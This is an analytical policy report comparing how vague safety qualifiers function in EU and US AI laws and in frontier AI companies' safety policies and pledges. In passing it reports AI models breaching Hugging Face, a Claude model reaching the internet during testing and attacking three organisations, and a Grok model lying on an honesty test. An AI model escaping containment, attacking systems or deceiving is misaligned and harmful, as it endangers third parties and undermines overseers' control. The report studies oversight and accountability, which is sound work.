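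"Proportionate" means that the amount of scrutiny and documentation should match the systemic risk, so a developer can test a weak model less thoroughly than a powerful one. The general EU principle of proportionality is broader and requires a regulator's measures to be suitable, necessary and balanced. A policy article, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), treats how much evaluation effort the law can justify as an open question and calls for scientific methods to help answer it. Without such methods, a developer and the regulator could agree on the principle and still disagree about whether a model needs a week of testing or three months.

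Signatories to the Code should also read its commitments in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. This rule of purposive interpretation would make it hard for a developer to defend a token test by arguing that the Code sets no minimum number of attempts. The rule helps guard against narrow readings of "appropriate", but it applies only to developers that choose to use the Code. Others may show compliance with the Act in a different way.

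### How developers contested feasibility during drafting

Developers began to argue about feasibility well before the Code was final. In the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a joint submission in the German parliament's lobby register, unnamed providers of general-purpose models objected to measures they called "not technically feasible". They asked for the principles of proportionality and feasibility to be "better reflected" in the next draft.

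Some of their objections were technical. They said that nobody can remove data from a model after training, and that a developer cannot monitor a model it does not deploy itself. They also argued that large-scale discrimination is especially hard to measure because it depends heavily on how others use the model. The final Code left large-scale discrimination out of the risks that every signatory must assess. The submission may not have caused this change, since other groups also took part in the drafting.

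Other objections had little to do with technical limits. The companies opposed disclosing a model's number of parameters, the values it learns in training. A developer knows this number, and the companies' concern was trade secrecy. They called repeating evaluations every six months "overly burdensome", which is an argument about cost. They also called deep access to their models for outside evaluators a "red line", because of security and intellectual property. These may be good reasons to change a measure, but a regulator that accepted them as proof of infeasibility would be defining the word much more broadly than the Commission does in its Article 50 guidelines.

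The companies also tried to change the qualifiers themselves. In the copyright section, they wanted "reasonable efforts" instead of "best efforts". They objected to a security measure that would have required confidential computing (protecting data while a chip processes it) "once available and practical", saying that such future requirements create uncertainty. The clause would have required nothing until the technology was ready, so it was already much weaker than a technology-forcing rule.

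### A possible first test

The Commission may soon have to apply some of these words to actual conduct. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

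An investigation would probably concern the duties for general-purpose models, not Article 9(5) or Article 50(2). It would therefore test "appropriate", "proportionate" and perhaps "state of the art", but not "technically feasible" directly. The companies would struggle to argue that stronger containment was impossible, because a developer can already disconnect a test environment from the internet. They could argue that total isolation would have made the tests less realistic, or that their precautions were proportionate to the risk they could foresee. The Commission could reply that, on a purposive reading, a model able to attack other organisations needs strict containment before anyone tests that ability.

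The Act exempts research activities, and lawyers were already disputing its reach when Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported on the Commission's inquiries in October. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the courts reject that view, the companies could win without having to show that their safeguards were appropriate.

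## "Reasonable" and "appropriate" in American AI laws

American negligence law requires AI developers, like everyone else, to take reasonable care not to injure people. In 2024 California's legislature tried to put this standard into a statute on frontier AI models, but the governor vetoed it. The laws that California and New York have passed since then mostly require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

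### How a court decides what was reasonable

The best-known test comes from Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge broke loose in the harbour while its attendant was ashore. Under Hand's test, a firm is negligent if it leaves out a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the harm it would do (L), or B < P × L.

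Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the burden has to be compared with the reduction in expected harm. Suppose that delaying a release for extra testing would cost a developer $20 million. The testing would lower the chance that criminals use the model in a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage, from 0.4% to 0.1%. This would reduce expected harm by $30 million, so reasonable care requires the testing. If the testing lowered the chance only to 0.3%, it would reduce expected harm by only $10 million, and the formula would not require it.

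"Feasible", as American courts read it in workplace law, would require the testing in both cases if the industry could afford $20 million. The British test with a disproportion factor of 3 would also require it in both. But reasonable care can also be stricter than "feasible", because the formula, like the British test, makes no exception for precautions an industry can't afford. Juries seldom see the formula. They decide what a reasonable firm would have done, usually after an accident has made the danger look obvious.

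Hand had already ruled on industry custom in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs without working radio receivers lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Their crews had missed weather warnings that would have kept them in harbour. Most tug owners did not supply receivers at the time, but Hand still found the tugs unseaworthy. Receivers were cheap, and he wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

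An AI developer therefore can't escape liability just by showing that its rivals take the same risks. The British knitwear employers had more success with a similar argument, but they had followed a clear official code. The word "available" also limits the ruling. Tug owners could buy a receiver in a shop, whereas OSHA may base a rule on technology still in development.

### California's vetoed bill

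California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047, 2024) would have required developers of the most expensive models to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against critical harms. Such harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

The bill also prohibited the release of a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable such harm. This clause concerned the risk that remained, so a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution might still have had to withhold its model.

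To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. The court would also have compared the protocol with those of other developers with similarly powerful models. The bill called these factors "relevant but not conclusive", so matching competitors' protocols would have helped a developer but not settled the case, much as in *The T.J. Hooper*.

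Since negligence law already required reasonable care, SB 1047's main addition was enforcement. People can usually sue for negligence only after they have been harmed. Under the bill, California's Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a violation beforehand. The penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have reached 10% of the value of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $50 million for the first violation and $150 million for later ones. Developers would also have needed an independent audit every year.

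Earlier versions of the bill had required "reasonable assurance" of safety. That phrase concerns how confident a developer must be in the result, while "reasonable care" concerns how the developer acts. Opponents said the bill would make developers prove that no use of a model could be catastrophic. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out that the text expressly said reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", and suggests that this misreading helped get the phrase removed. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* cites a TechCrunch report that many of the final amendments followed Anthropic's suggestions.

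Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 student note in the *Washington University Law Review*, reports that his concerns included fragmented regulation and the bill's focus on large models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The note adds that the bill covered a new model only if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations, costing over $100 million. Analysts expected the cost of that much computing to fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, so the duty of reasonable care would have stopped applying to some very capable models.

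### From reasonable care to published frameworks

California's next law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. A California State Assembly analysis described it as "much narrower" than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". The law requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of its models.

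SB 53 does not specify how much risk is too much or which safeguards a developer needs. Its opening findings say that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care", but the operative sections don't turn this into a duty. The developer's own wording therefore largely determines how strong its obligation is. The state can enforce a promise to keep a dangerous model off the market, but a developer that promises only to consider the risks before release may comply by considering them and releasing the model anyway.

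New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act moved in the same direction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, having already agreed with lawmakers to amend it. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison, that version prohibited large developers from deploying a model if this would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed the prohibition, the annual audit and the special protection for whistleblowers.

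| Law | Main safety duty | Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Required outside audit | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Yes | Every year | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | No | None | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
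| RAISE Act, original | Publish and maintain a safety protocol | Yes | Every year | $10 million, then $30 million | Replaced in March 2026 |
| RAISE Act, amended | Publish a framework and follow it | No | None | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Federal draft | Publish a framework and follow it | No | Twice a year | $1 million per violation per day | Discussion draft of June 2026 |

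The amended RAISE Act's wording is still slightly stricter than SB 53's. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. A developer could describe its approach in general terms, but would find it harder to describe in detail how it handles a risk without naming some procedures. New York's financial regulator, which will oversee the act, can issue further rules, although it is unclear whether it could require a particular level of safety. Another New York State Senate bill, introduced in May 2026, would settle this by directing the regulator to set minimum standards that prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk".

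Colorado's 2024 AI act applied the negligence standard to algorithmic discrimination. In its original form, the act required developers and users of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to take reasonable care to protect people from such discrimination. A developer that supplied the documents and notices listed in the act would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. An opponent could have rebutted this presumption, but in practice much of the duty would have become paperwork. Legislators postponed the act in 2025, before it took effect.

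### The federal draft and its cost-benefit test

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, copies much of SB 53 and adds a standard for adequate safeguards. Licensed auditors would assess whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The draft defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

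The draft's definition resembles the Hand formula, but it applies to the whole model instead of to each precaution. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion of benefits and carries an expected catastrophic loss of $50 billion. A $10 million safeguard would cut the expected loss to $10 billion. The Hand formula requires the safeguard, since it would prevent $40 billion of expected harm. Under the draft's definition, the model is acceptable without the safeguard because its benefits already exceed the expected loss, so the definition allows more avoidable danger the more useful a model is.

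The consequences of failing the test are also uncertain. The draft penalises a developer that breaks its own framework, doesn't hire an auditor or withholds information from one. An auditor can recommend corrections, but the developer has to report only the actions it has taken, "if any". The draft leaves later regulations to specify when a correction becomes compulsory.

The federal draft also weakens the word "appropriate". SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework every year and update it "as appropriate", so a court could find that an update was due. The draft requires an update "if such developer determines appropriate", and a court would have difficulty overruling a judgment that the statute expressly gives to the developer.

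For three years, the draft would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It could therefore displace parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, although states could still regulate models after deployment. The draft preserves remedies under state common law, including negligence claims.

### Whether SB 53 rewards vague promises

Suppose developer A's framework promises at least 14 days of testing for biological risks before each release, and developer B's promises "appropriate" testing. Each releases a model after two days of tests. The Attorney General can prove A's violation with the dates when testing began and the model was released. To prove B's violation, the state would need experts to testify that two days was not enough, and B would call its own experts to disagree. The two companies behaved identically, but A runs a greater legal risk because it made the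 clearer promise.

Several parts of SB 53 work against this incentive. A framework that omits one of the ten subjects does not comply, and publishing it can itself lead to a penalty. A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results before or when it releases each new model. If the summaries were detailed enough, outsiders could see how little testing B had done.

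The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. If B claimed that it had tested the model exhaustively, the state could use the claim against it even though the framework was vague. The law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The prohibition also gives a cautious developer a reason to say less. The federal draft prohibits only knowing misstatements in the reports on each model.

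SB 53 protects safety staff who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection doesn't depend on the framework's wording, so an employee of B could report such a danger even if B had broken no promise.

Reputation may matter too. Another law firm's analysis, Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, lists loss of public goodwill among the risks of non-compliance. But customers can recognise a broken promise more easily than a vague one, so bad publicity could also fall mainly on A. California's legislature found that developers' voluntary reports had not been consistent or sufficient, which suggests that reputational pressure alone was too weak.

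The fine gives developers little reason to be vague, because $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the framework duty covers. Developers lose the most from a precise promise when it would force them to cancel or delay a valuable release. They therefore probably have the strongest incentive to be vague in promises to stop, and a weaker one for routine procedures such as publishing a report.

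There is not yet enough evidence to tell which effect is stronger. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the state's annual reports, which begin in January 2027, will cover incidents and whistleblower complaints, not the quality of frameworks. A useful study would count the commitments in each developer's framework that include a number, a deadline or a named test, before and after the law. Meta replaced a promised halt with a test of "acceptable" risk, which is the kind of change the incentive would produce, but one example can't show that SB 53 caused it.

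SB 1047 required developers to state their commitments objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether they had kept them. Developer B's promise of "appropriate" testing would probably have failed that requirement, whatever testing B did. The student note's criticism that self-assessment encourages superficial compliance therefore applies more strongly to SB 53, which has neither this clause nor a compulsory audit.

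### Whether voluntary standards already bind developers

Even without a statute, a voluntary standard can affect what a court considers reasonable. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that such standards "already carry legal force" through negligence law. Its main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The paper cites the tugboat case to show that American courts look at reasonable practice, not just common practice.

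This argument is partly right. The tugboat ruling shows that following custom is not always a defence, but it doesn't make a voluntary standard binding. Courts generally accept such standards as evidence of what a reasonable firm would do, but a jury may decide that reasonable care required more or less than the standard. A developer that followed the NIST framework could also cite it in its defence.

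If criminals used an AI model to disable a hospital's computers and a patient died, the patient's family would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care to a stranger who had never used its product. They would then have to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer had failed to take. The NIST framework could help, but it mostly describes how to organise risk management, so the family could more easily use it to show that the developer kept poor records than that its model needed a particular filter.

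The family would also have to prove that the precaution would probably have prevented the death. The developer could reply that the criminals would have used a rival's model, or that the crime, rather than the developer's carelessness, was the legal cause. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if their security was inadequate, and argue that AI developers should have similar responsibility. The comparison is reasonable as a policy proposal, but nuclear power has its own liability statute, and a court would not have to extend that statute's principles to AI.

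A developer's own framework might be stronger evidence than the NIST guide. SB 53 preserves rights and remedies under other laws, and California law presumes negligence when someone violates a statute and causes the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent. Because SB 53 requires developers to comply with their frameworks, the family could argue that breaking a promise in the framework triggers this presumption. The developer would answer that only the Attorney General can seek the act's penalties, and that a company shouldn't owe strangers more than reasonable care just because it promised more.

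No American court appears to have decided that question or whether ignoring the NIST framework is negligent. If courts accepted the family's argument, SB 53 would give developers a stronger reason to be vague, because damages for a disaster could be thousands of times the $1 million penalty.

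## Safeguards that companies judge sufficient for themselves

SB 53 makes large developers follow the safety frameworks they write, so their obligations depend largely on the wording they choose. A frontier safety policy is a developer's published document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Most such policies let the developer decide whether its own safeguards are good enough.

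### What five companies promise

The policies share a basic design. A company names dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, tests its models for them, and adds safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. The qualifiers often appear in the last step. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

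The table lists one safeguard from each company and gives the date of the policy version, because companies revise these policies often. Anthropic alone issued five versions between February and July 2026. The entries for Google and xAI draw on Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to these policies. The last row comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

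| Company and version | Safeguard | Limiting words | Who decides | Can an outsider review the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Protections before releasing a "High" capability model | Must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | OpenAI's leadership | Only if OpenAI invites one |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | New safety tests when a model changes | Only for "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" | Google | Only if Google invites one |
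| xAI, August 2025 | No release of a model that lies too often | More than 50% of the time on a test called MASK | xAI | Outsiders can repeat the test but can't block a release |
| Meta, version 1.1 (2025) and its successor (2026) | Protection of "critical" models against theft | "Technically feasible and commercially practicable" | Meta | The clause gives no right of review |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A case that misuse or theft of a model won't lead to catastrophe | A "strong argument"; Anthropic expects to meet this but doesn't guarantee it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Sometimes, but the reviewer has no veto |

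Some company leaders want more outside scrutiny. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all favour independent testing of frontier models before the public can use them.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry include a "strong argument" standard, which applies, for example, to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The developer should argue convincingly that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing the model. Somebody has to judge both how strong the argument is and what counts as a significant increase. The standard binds Anthropic itself only in certain situations that depend on its competitors.

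Anthropic's statements about its own conduct become weaker as the danger grows. It expects to meet the recommendation for the basic weapons threshold. For the next threshold, which covers models that could replace the few experts able to design new weapons, it promises to extend its existing protections and advise policymakers, but doesn't say that it expects to meet the recommendation. For models that could automate AI research, it "broadly" expects to lead the industry in reducing risk and offers no guarantee about how safe such models will be. Meta's security promises also become weaker at the most dangerous level. The policies therefore offer the least assurance where a failure would do the most damage, which is understandable because nobody yet knows how to protect such models.

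Anthropic makes one much firmer promise: to keep its present protections against weapons misuse or replace them with others at least as robust. The present protections include filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers. The promise sets a baseline rather than an absolute level of safety, so an outsider with access could compare a new filter with the old one.

### Three kinds of softness

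A safety commitment can be weak because its standard is vague, because the company judges its own compliance, or because it only states an aim and doesn't promise anything. These weaknesses often occur together, but they need different remedies.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 shows how vague wording can leave a company's commitments open to dispute. OpenAI classified the model as "High" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Gallagher argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, or behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long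 periods.

OpenAI also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. On its reading, the safeguards therefore depended on a condition it could not reliably detect. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the original wording was clear. They may well be right, but no independent body could settle the dispute before OpenAI released the model.

More precise wording would have helped OpenAI's critics, but xAI's policy shows that it isn't enough. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The limit was clear, but xAI had written it and also decided whether it applied. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just within the limit.

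The number still had some value because anybody could compare 71.9 with 50, which isn't possible with a term like "sufficiently minimize". When a company applies a standard to itself, making the standard precise therefore helps people notice a breach but doesn't help them stop it.

Google's policy combines both weaknesses. In February 2026 it released a new version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. This looks like "a material increase in performance", which should have led to new risk evaluations. When the Midas Project asked about them, Google first said that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the new version, then added that further tests had confirmed its safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out seven days later with separate safety documentation,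 and Gallagher infers that Deep Think was already running on that model. The inference is plausible, though Google may have done all the testing its policy required. Outsiders can't tell, because Google decides what counts as "material" and what to publish.

An outside judge can make up for a vague standard. "Reasonable care" is vague, but it can cost a firm a great deal of money because a jury applies it. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) argues that AI providers, by contrast, are increasingly setting the standards for their own systems.

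A better definition or an outside judge would do little to strengthen a statement of aims. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment and other safeguards. It describes these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", so missing one is not a breach, though it promises to grade its progress openly. Anthropic also says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal easier just because it can't achieve it, but this too is an aim rather than a commitment.

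By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of the Roadmap's goals, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). It had launched a set of ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how different data retention rules could improve its safeguards. A company can do both without making any model safer, at least at first. These results are evidence that public goals can get work started, but weaker evidence that such goals will lead to protections that are expensive or delay a release.

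Anthropic's Risk Reports, published every three to six months, are a less obvious case. They assess the risks of the company's models and describe the safeguards in place. Anthropic promises to keep to those descriptions "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". Suppose a report describes a filter on all requests about dangerous viruses, and Anthropic switches the filter off for some customers the following month. To comply, it must disclose the change, which it can do in a later report, but it doesn't have to keep the filter on.

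### Who checks Anthropic's judgment

Anthropic's policy provides more outside review than the other clauses in the table, but under narrow conditions. A full external review is required only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the relevant threshold, the automation of AI research. Its executives, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (which can appoint directors) can each decide that the omissions are significant. The Trust can also request a review at any time.

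When a review takes place, the reviewer sees nearly everything and must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewer publishes any disagreements, usually within 30 days, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether to go ahead. About once a year, a separate review checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's procedures, but it explicitly does not assess the results. It could therefore find that the right two people approved a risk assessment on time, even if the assessment was wrong.

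Employees provide another check, since at least 200 of them receive the full report and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. This makes it harder to hide a weak argument within the company, but no harder for the company to act on one.

Anthropic has also kept this policy separate from the Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it wrote for SB 53. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. If that is right, California can enforce the vaguer document, while the more detailed promises remain voluntary.

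### The case for flexibility

Companies argue that a fixed list of safeguards soon goes out of date. In its current policy, Anthropic calls such lists "overly rigid" for future models, and several years of experience support this view. Its 2023 policy prescribed details such as how much computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities during tests. It also called for a sixfold safety buffer, so that the company would detect a dangerous capability well before a larger model had it. The company later concluded that the science couldn't support a precise buffer. Dropping the number was reasonable, because a buffer that nobody can measure reliably only appears to provide safety.

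Testing every three months is a more doubtful example. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its most recent evaluations had been three days late, and extended the interval to six months. It said the short interval had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. That may be true, but the company could have allowed a short extension for better tests without doubling the interval. Outsiders could recognize the delay as a lapse only because the policy specified a number of months instead of promising to test "regularly".

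The same review found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. This lapse mattered more than the delay, because a model that performs badly without these techniques may seem safer than it is. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. It concluded from all these lapses that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance, though the missing techniques are stronger evidence for better tracking than for more flexibility.

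Obsolescence is also a weaker argument against a list for a company than for a regulator, because a company can replace its list within weeks. OSHA's chromium limit stayed in place for 35 years because changing a federal rule is slow. Anthropic revised its policy four times in the 19 weeks after introducing the current version in February 2026.

A better argument is that strict rules put pressure on the people who apply them. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it put "an enormous amount of pressure" on the company to find that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. If a model had crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have had to slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but applying the thresholds requires judgment.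 In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, and admitted that ruling this out was becoming more subjective than it would like.

The temptation to understate what a model can do is a good reason not to let a company decide alone whether a strict rule applies to it. It is a weaker reason for relaxing the rule, because an outside evaluator with less to lose could make the same decision. Relaxing the rule reduces the temptation but also gives up the protection that the rule was meant to provide.

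Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, has defended flexible laws, arguing that the technology changes too quickly for legislators to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical details, but points out that companies don't write their own accounting rules either. In the United States, an independent board writes them under a federal regulator's supervision. A similar board for AI could update standards faster than a legislature and would have less reason than a developer to weaken them.

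A commitment can also let a company change its methods without letting it accept worse results. British inspectors let a firm depart from good practice if its alternative is at least as effective, and Anthropic's promise to keep its weapons filters or improve on them works the same way. A policy could list today's safeguards, allow better substitutes, and require the company to publish a comparison of the old and new safeguards before it switches. The company could then adopt new techniques but could not cite the need for them as a reason to accept more risk.

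### The Seoul commitments

Two collective pledges were meant to bring the companies' policies closer together. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

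Under the Seoul text, a company that can't make its safeguards work must stop, whereas most qualified duties would let it carry on without them. Article 9 of the EU AI Act has a similar effect on high-risk systems, because it requires their remaining risk to be acceptable.

Each company sets its own thresholds and judges what is "adequate", which weakens the pledge. Suppose developer A treats a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a catastrophe as intolerable and developer B sets its limit at 1 in 100. If each has a model with an annual risk of 1 in 1,000, A must stop and B may continue, and both would keep the same pledge. Companies can also revise their thresholds. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, and the company missed its deadline for a fuller version by six months.

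Anthropic's current policy is hard to reconcile with the pledge. The company will argue that its models are safe, but it won't commit unconditionally to keeping risks as low as it recommends for the industry. It could answer that its recommendations are not the thresholds it promised in Seoul. That would be consistent, but readers would have to work out which thresholds still require the company to stop.

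### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and six companies signed the second pledge on 29 September 2026. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) The two-page text sets out four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

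1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
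4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, citing a White House statement, says the controls are to be "robust" and the internal team "empowered". Both words are vague. "Independent" is easier to check, since an outsider can find out whether an auditor owns shares in the company or a committee member works for it. But even a fully independent auditor may rely on the company's own definition of a robust control.

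The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but it leaves open the possibility of later laws or regulations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the Accord as only "a start". The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that it will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed.

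The Accord originally had no deadlines. The White House announced five on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The last column of the table shows what someone outside the company could establish after each date.

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team exists, but not how much power it has |
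| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company has hired one |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Whether it has published them and how specific they are |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless the company publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for independent directors to meet as a committee and check compliance | Whether the committee met, although a missed meeting would not break the promise |

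The last commitment, about the board meeting, has the softest wording. It is the only one for which the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, uses "will aim to". A company has far more control over its board's calendar than over the security of an AI model, so infeasibility can hardly explain the qualifier.

The other four commitments set firm deadlines but only vaguely define what companies must do. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 30 December for a two-week study of one product. Stan notes that there is no date by which the auditors must finish. Each company sets its own "minimum internal standards", so six companies could adopt six different minimums.

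The Accord brings in an outside auditor, which the Seoul commitments didn't require, and its deadlines make some failures easy to see. But it sets no level of risk at which a company must stop. If an auditor found that a model could escape its test environment, the company would have to fix the problem, but nothing in the Accord's four layers would require it to suspend the model in the meantime. The Seoul commitments do require companies to stop, but let each company decide when that requirement applies. A pledge that combined the two would let the auditor judge whether a model had crossed a published threshold.

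### What scores can measure

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues examined an earlier set of eight promises that 16 companies had made to the Biden administration from 2023. They turned the promises into detailed criteria and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

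A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. The company may still have protected its models and had good reasons to keep its security measures secret. A company can also score well by describing weak measures in detail. The study is therefore good evidence that the public could not verify the security promise, but it does not reliably measure how secure the models were.

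In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can be catastrophic. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice from the 12 frameworks on every criterion would have scored 52%.

That last figure helps test claims of infeasibility. If one developer has already committed to a practice, its rivals need a specific reason why they can't do the same, much as the best lead refinery counted against the others. But the refinery's air was measured, whereas a framework shows only what a company has agreed to do. xAI's 50% limit would look good in a study of policy texts, even though the company released a model that exceeded it.

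When a pledge is vague, the scorer also has to supply the missing standard. To score the Accord's "robust" controls, one researcher might award 25% each for a written policy, a named executive, an alarm for unauthorised internet access and an outside test. A company with the first three would score 75%. Another might check only whether the controls stopped every attempted escape in a trial, and give the same company zero after a single failure. Neither score would prove that the company had kept or broken its promise, because "robust" is compatible with both methods.

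Such scores are still useful for comparing companies on the same criteria, or one company over time. They can also show which promises are too vague to check. But a policy's average score can hide the provision that matters most, such as whether the company must stop when its safeguards fail. Readers who want to know how much protection a policy gives should check that provision before the total.

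## Commitments that depend on what competitors do

A developer that keeps a demanding safety promise while its rivals make none may lose customers and staff to them. So some developers have made their promises depend on what their rivals do. The most detailed example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has treated competitors in three different ways since 2023.

### From an emergency exception to a general condition

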